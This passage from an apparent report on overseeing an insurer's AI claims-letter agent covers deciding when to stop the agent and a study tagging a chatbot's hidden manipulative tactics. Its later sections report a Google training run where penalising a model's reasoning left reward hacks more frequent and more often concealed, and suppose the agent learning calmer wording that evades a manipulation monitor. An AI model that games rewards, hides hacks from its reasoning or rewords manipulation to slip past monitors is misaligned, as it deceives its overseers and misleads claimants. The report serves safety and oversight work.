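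Calls make sense for claimants who wrote something like "I suppose that's the end of it". About 40% of them are mistaken, and if the correction convinces half of those, 20% are still mistaken. Less than 6% of silent claimants are still mistaken after a correction, so calling all of them costs more than it saves, and a check of understanding that requires these calls is an expensive way to protect small claims. On the same figures, calling a silent claimant is worthwhile once a lost appeal would cost more than about £1,450, so the insurer could reserve the calls for larger claims and rely on the extended deadline for the rest.

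To decide whether to stop the agent, the insurer needs the probability that the agent itself is misleading people. Suppose that one update in ten raises the share of claimants who are mistaken from 10% to 12%, and that the others have no effect. The running bet that compares the agent's claimants with the holdout group measures the evidence directly. When the pot reaches £10, the claimants' answers are about ten times as likely if the agent has this effect as if it has none. The odds that the update is harmful then rise from 1:9 to 10:9, a probability of 53%, which is not quite enough to stop the agent. At £20 the probability is 69%, and the insurer should stop it.

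During the stop, claimants should get the plain notice. The £30,000 is the cost of answering the questions the notice leaves open. If the problem began with an update, the insurer can also restore the previous version of the agent. This costs much less, so it requires less evidence.

### Showing readers what the monitor found

The insurer could also pass the monitor's findings on to the claimant. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 488 people in the US who asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had a hidden harmful goal, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

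About half of the participants used an ordinary chat window. The others saw a notice after the chatbot's third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply named the type of pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Participants could open a reply to see the manipulative phrase, how it might work on them and what goal it might serve.

The tags reduced the shift in belief towards the chatbot's goal from 15.3 points to 3.3 on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants who saw the tags also trusted the chatbot's intentions less (3.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 5.0). Yet they questioned its motives in fewer than 5% of their messages and offered no resistance at all in 40%. A claimant who sees such a warning may likewise never mention it, so the insurer can't use the number of complaints to tell whether the warning worked.

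This result is more promising than the earlier finding that warnings about a biased writing assistant did not reduce its influence. Naming a tactic next to the phrase that uses it may work better than a general caution, but Smith and colleagues tested the notice, tags, explanations and summary together, so they can't tell which helped.

The tags were also unusually accurate because the chatbot had to choose a tactic and a goal before it wrote each reply, and the interface displayed these choices. Smith and colleagues had first tried to detect the tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed with each other only moderately, and a language model's agreement with them was barely above chance.

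The insurer's agent has no such plan to display, so the insurer would have to generate the tags from the text. With the false alarm rate used earlier, about 24 of every 25 tags would be wrong. The experiment didn't test false tags on an honest chatbot, so it doesn't show how much harm they would do. But the accurate tags lowered people's trust in the advice as a whole, and a false one could lead a claimant to doubt a true sentence such as "you can appeal until 30 March". Alerts from the used-car monitor were more often correct, yet many buyers still paid too much. For claimants, a plain statement of their rights is safer than a warning about the letter's style.

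### Training the agent on the monitor's alarms

An insurer with thousands of flagged letters may want to use them to train the agent, penalising it whenever the monitor raises an alarm. This can backfire, because the agent may learn to avoid the penalty by misleading people in ways the monitor doesn't detect, rather than by misleading fewer people.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how this happened by accident at Google, when a penalty for taking shortcuts during a training run also applied to the model's reasoning. The shortcuts were a form of reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task as intended. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. The frequency of terms related to hacking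 fell by 61%, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If hacks became more common at the same rate as their signs, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The model mentioned 89 of the first 100 and 80 of the later 126, so the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. A monitor that counted suspicious words in the model's reasoning would have shown a large improvement over the same period.

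Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty no longer took the reasoning as input. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. Google cites this episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

*CoT Monitoring*, an earlier OpenAI paper, found that adding a monitor of the agent's written reasoning to the training reward can produce more capable and better-aligned agents if the optimisation is light. It also found that reading the reasoning can detect hacking far better than watching only actions and outputs. An insurer that trains on the reasoning monitor's signal therefore risks ruining one of its best monitors for a temporary gain.

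The same thing could happen with the letters. Suppose the insurer trains the agent with a penalty for every alarm about fear, guilt or urgency, and alarms fall from 835 to 300 a month. The agent may have stopped frightening people, or it may have replaced "you could face serious legal costs" with a calm paragraph about how seldom the insurer changes its decisions, which the monitor doesn't flag. If the survey still finds that 14% of claimants are mistaken, the training has made the problem harder to detect but hasn't reduced it.

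Changing the agent by hand carries a milder version of this risk. If the insurer tries 20 prompts and keeps the one with the fewest alarms, that prompt may produce clearer letters, or it may produce the same hints in calmer words. It is safer to use alarms to find a cause and remove it, for example by withholding the claim amount from the agent.

In either case, the insurer needs at least one measure that is not used to train the agent or choose its prompts. The survey is the best candidate because it measures claimants' beliefs directly, and the outside firm can keep the responses from the people who train the agent. If the insurer rewards the agent for good survey results, the agent could learn to write letters that teach claimants the correct answers, and the insurer would need new questions to find out what claimants had understood.
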